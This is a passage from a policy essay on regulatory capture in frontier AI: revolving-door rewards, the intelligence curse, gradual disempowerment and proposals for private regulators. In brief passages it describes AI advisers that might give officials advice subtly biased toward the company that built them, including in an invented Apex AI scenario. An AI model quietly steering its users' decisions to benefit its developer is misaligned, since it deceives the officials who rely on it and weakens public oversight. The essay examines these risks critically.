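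Some of this dependence results from government budgets. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American limits on chip exports. Politicians from both parties have supported the controls, but Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and its computer systems are out of date. He acknowledges that the British and American safety institutes recruited capable staff despite government pay scales.

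*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves proposed that federal agencies learn to assess powerful AI systems quickly. It also criticises AI companies for offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for lighter regulation, and for using competition with other countries to justify the request.

The Pentagon appears to depend on the AI industry more than on any one developer for its AI systems, since OpenAI took over Anthropic's role on the day Anthropic lost it. An agency that had built years of work around one company's models would find it harder to switch.

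Dependence on AI systems could also affect decisions directly. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warns that AI advisers might give advice that subtly favours the company that built them. The company might have trained them to, or nobody might have checked whether the training had this effect. By following this advice, an official could favour the company without wanting a job there or even knowing about the bias.

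### Money, political power and more money

The idea that favours build on one another comes mainly from the economist Luigi Zingales. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which a company uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. Market power makes a company better able to influence politics. It also gives the company more reason to do so, because a very profitable company with few competitors has more to fear from a hostile government.

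His most extreme example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in exchange for a renewed monopoly. By 1764 it effectively ruled Bengal. It kept at least part of its monopoly until 1833 through lobbying and bribes.

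In modern cases the exchange is harder to see. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 per cent of its $80 billion revenue. Zingales thinks companies need to spend so little partly because the public is badly organised and partly because officials know that business can shut them out after they leave office. He writes that the rarity of such ostracism "is a proof of how effective it is". This argument is weak because ostracism would be equally rare if companies never threatened it.

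Zingales also describes how the bank Citicorp and the insurer Travelers merged in 1998 to form Citigroup, although the law did not allow banks and insurers to combine. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, worked to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House of Representatives passed its version of the bill by 343 votes to 86, and Citigroup hired him that October for $15 million a year. No court or official inquiry has found that the job was payment for his support. The large majority suggests that the change had plenty of other supporters. Rubin also had relevant experience for the job, having helped to run the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

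A study by Thomas Lambert, which Zingales cites, is better evidence. Lambert found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, though those banks may have differed from the others in ways that affected enforcement.

Feedback between money and power can fade out or keep growing. Suppose a favour worth $100 million gives a company enough extra influence to win another worth $50 million, which leads to one worth $25 million, and so on. The favours would add up to $200 million. If each favour instead led to another worth 10 per cent more, the company's advantage would keep growing. Zingales does not estimate which case is more common, and neither do the studies of politically connected companies in Russia, Thailand and the formerly communist countries.

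American history also includes reversals of corporate power. The industrial giants of the late nineteenth century had enormous political influence, but Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened competition law in 1914 and broke up the big banking groups in 1933. Zingales calls this four decades of "great pain and effort".

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, but the commissioners unanimously closed the case in 2013. Zingales wonders whether access to the White House played a part, since people from Google and associated organisations visited it 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. Many of those visits could have come after the case closed. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained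 a monopoly.

AI could strengthen the feedback because an AI company can use its own product to win influence. Hadshar imagines lobbying campaigns that AI tailors to each member of Congress, with offers of money and advanced AI assistance for re-election. A company would gain most if its best systems were unavailable to others, because opponents who could buy the same systems could use them to organise against it.

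### Power that people cannot take back

Hadshar mainly worries that AI might leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Governments have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can delay them and workers can strike. Healthy and educated citizens also produce more and pay more tax, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. If AI did most of these people's work, whoever controlled it would need much less cooperation.

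In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the economic side of this problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people because it hardly depends on their taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might do the same, and it would have a strong reason to keep those companies happy. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so established institutions may be able to resist the curse.

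*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if nobody set out to seize power. Companies, governments and the media would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better. People would then lose the influence they had as workers, officials and soldiers, and voting might do little to restore it. Each change could make the next one harder to resist, for instance if companies used their growing wealth to shape the law.

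Hadshar gives three reasons why extreme concentration could last. People without valuable labour to withhold could achieve little by striking, and an uprising would face automated forces. AI systems could go on pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. If one country or group dominated the whole world, no outside power could bring it down.

The argument depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy and the armed forces. Hadshar accepts that progress may level off, that automated research may not give one developer a lasting lead, and that people in power today will try hard to keep it. Power is also still widely spread by her standard, since no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income. The premise is a serious possibility, but the evidence for it comes from reasoning and loose historical comparisons.

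It is also unclear how much official favours contribute to this danger. If automation removes people's influence as thoroughly as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it could do so even under honest officials. If its effects are mild, later governments can probably undo most favours, as they have in other industries. Favours would matter most if automation were powerful but control of it could still depend on a few early decisions, such as whether two leading developers may merge or who may inspect their models.

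Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. The American government puts AI development under a council of officials and company executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the president drops the plan. Apex gets its way by placing its own people in office and supplying the government's information, without needing to offer anybody a later job.

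### Would officials believe in the reward?

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model of repeated dealings, a company can credibly promise officials a larger reward when it has more to gain from their future decisions. If decisions about frontier AI are unusually valuable to companies, the largest reward they can credibly promise should also be unusually large. This is an inference from the model, since De Chiara and Schwarz did not write about AI companies.

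A promise of a later job should also be more believable when there are few companies, because each one deals with the same agencies repeatedly and officials can easily see where their predecessors went. Zingales adds that the promise depends on whether the company will still exist. At the height of the financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was hard to believe because the bank might have collapsed, whereas JPMorgan Chase was likely to survive. He also expects companies to have more influence when they are the only employers of a particular kind of specialist, such as nuclear engineers.

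Specialists in frontier AI policy have somewhat more choice. An official who understands how to evaluate frontier models could work for several developers, a cloud company or a research institute, so any one company has less influence over her. She might still be lenient towards all of them to improve her chances of being hired, as patent examiners were with law firms near the ones that later hired them.

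The reward would be less credible if both sides believed the competition would end soon. Suppose Hale and an AI company both expect one licence to settle the competition for good. The company would then have no later officials to impress by rewarding Hale, so the exchange would fail, as it does in the one-round version of the model. It would also fail if both sides knew the competition would end in three years. The company would have no reason to reward the official who made the last decision, so that official would have no reason to grant the favour, and the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier decision.

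Some exchange would still be possible if the date were uncertain. With De Chiara and Schwarz's numbers, the largest credible premium falls from 2.8 to about 1.6 if there is a one-in-three chance after each round that later decisions will no longer matter. If the stakes were ten times as high, it would rise to nearly 16. So a company that expects rapid change could still make a believable promise if it had enough to gain in the meantime.

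The company could also pay in advance. Cash does not work this way in the model, but shares might, because their value depends on what the official decides. If Hale owned $1 million of the company's shares and her approval raised their price by 5 per cent, she would gain $50,000 without having to trust a promise.

However, early payment is easier to detect than a job years later. Senior American officials have to disclose their shareholdings, and federal law generally bars them from working on matters in which they have a financial interest unless they receive a waiver. The most likely case is an official who joins the government from an AI company and keeps shares in it. That would be an ordinary conflict of interest, which rules about later jobs would do little to solve.

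### Rivals, the state and the people who would lose

Competition gives AI companies a reason to expose favours granted to their rivals. If the Commerce Department approved one developer's model and held back a competitor's similar model, the competitor would have the money and technical knowledge to complain. The companies also recruit from the same group of former officials, so no single company has all the connections.

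Rivals can still work together when they want the same rule. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Competition therefore protects better against favours for one company than against lenient rules for the whole industry.

Another objection is that the government has more power over the companies than they have over it. AIER, a free-market research institute, argues that Zingales overlooked the possibility that a government might take effective control of corporations. The American government's treatment of Anthropic and the government's power to decide who may use new models give some support to this objection. But Zingales did consider governments that are too strong, which may seize companies' profits or reserve business for their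 friends. He wants a balance of power between government and companies, with an impartial civil service and a competitive private sector.

A powerful government does not necessarily protect the public. Zingales describes countries where rulers hand out business privileges and countries where rich owners control the rulers as ending up much alike, with some moving back and forth between the two. Officials who have the power to ruin an AI company can use that power to demand favours from it. Hadshar likewise warns that stricter oversight might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for government officials to do so.

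The number of people who would lose is a stronger reason for optimism. AI politics fits Stigler's theory poorly. In that theory, an industry wins because its gains are concentrated while its opponents each lose too little to organise. But Ball lists schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI could threaten, and several of these already lobby very effectively. The public is also worried. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 per cent rated its benefits as high.

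But these groups do not all want the same thing. Lawyers may settle for a rule that protects their own work and not care who inspects frontier models. Resistance is also most useful early. If Hadshar is right, resisting would become harder as people's labour became less valuable and companies gained more control over what people read.

Governments need people who understand the technology, and many of those people have worked in the industry or hope to. Excluding all of them would leave officials more dependent on what the companies tell them. This counts against a blanket ban, though favours can still do harm.

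### A public regulator or competing private ones

Ball thinks a single government regulator for frontier AI would invite the capture it was supposed to prevent. He expects AI companies to influence it, but he is at least as worried about other industries. A central regulator could become a "legal chokepoint" where professions threatened by AI demand rules that protect them, such as a requirement that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

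He proposes a system of private regulators:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses several private regulators, each with technical competence and independence from the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of them, meet its safety and security standards and undergo an audit every year.
3. In return, people cannot sue the developer for damage that users cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
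4. A private regulator can withdraw a developer's protection. If the regulator itself is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection.

The collective penalty is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If one developer's badly supervised model caused a disaster, competitors under the same regulator would be penalised too, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax regulators.

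With so few frontier developers, the commission may find it hard to carry out its threat to revoke a private regulator's licence. If all the developers had joined the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once. A private regulator with three or four large clients would also lose significant income if one left, so it might be tempted to be lenient with them. Credit-rating agencies face a similar temptation, and their analysts have given higher ratings to companies that later hired them.

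Ball recognises that the private regulators would have to recruit from the industry. He suggests that staff might have to sell their shares, that people who had recently worked for a frontier developer might be barred from the regulators' boards, and that the law could limit the proportion of staff with industry experience. These safeguards cover people's past jobs and what they own, but none would stop an auditor from going easy on a developer she hoped to join next. The proposal would also need a cooling-off period for auditors. Even then, the government commission would still be worth capturing because it could revoke licences.

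Dickinson would prefer to have no special AI regulator. He thinks the general law on negligence, fraud and contracts can deal with most new technologies, and that technology companies would shape any statute written for them. Ball objects that juries without technical knowledge would set the standards, in whatever order cases arose. That unpredictability offers some protection against capture, because a company cannot cultivate jurors whom a court will choose at random years later. But the company can still hire better lawyers, and compensation comes only after someone has been harmed.

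Safety rules can also serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. R Street Institute applies the old theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the bootleggers who profited from bans on selling alcohol and the Baptists who believed in them. In AI, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from keeping competitors out. The theory explains why such different groups might support the same rule, but a rule can be good for the public even if a large company profits from it.

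Other researchers want to make public institutions harder to capture. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stricter transparency and ethics requirements. Zingales calls for better rules on the revolving door and more active enforcement of competition law. These measures partly conflict, because an agency may struggle to hire more experts if it also restricts their later jobs. Higher pay would help, as would basing the restrictions on which decisions a person made.

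The disagreement with Ball is partly about whether legislatures will ever pay for this. The export-control bureau's budget supports his pessimism, though the safety institutes' recruitment is evidence against it. Private regulators would need money too, and Ball expects philanthropists to provide plenty. But the dispute over Open Philanthropy's links to Biden's advisers suggests critics would soon question the donors' motives.

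Hadshar proposes spreading control. Where it is unsafe to give everybody access to the most capable systems, she would give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. She also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and contracts that prevent any one party from gaining too much influence over the government's AI. A company that wanted a favour would then have to win over several institutions, each able to check what the others had been told. This would slow decisions, and each added institution would need some of the same scarce experts.
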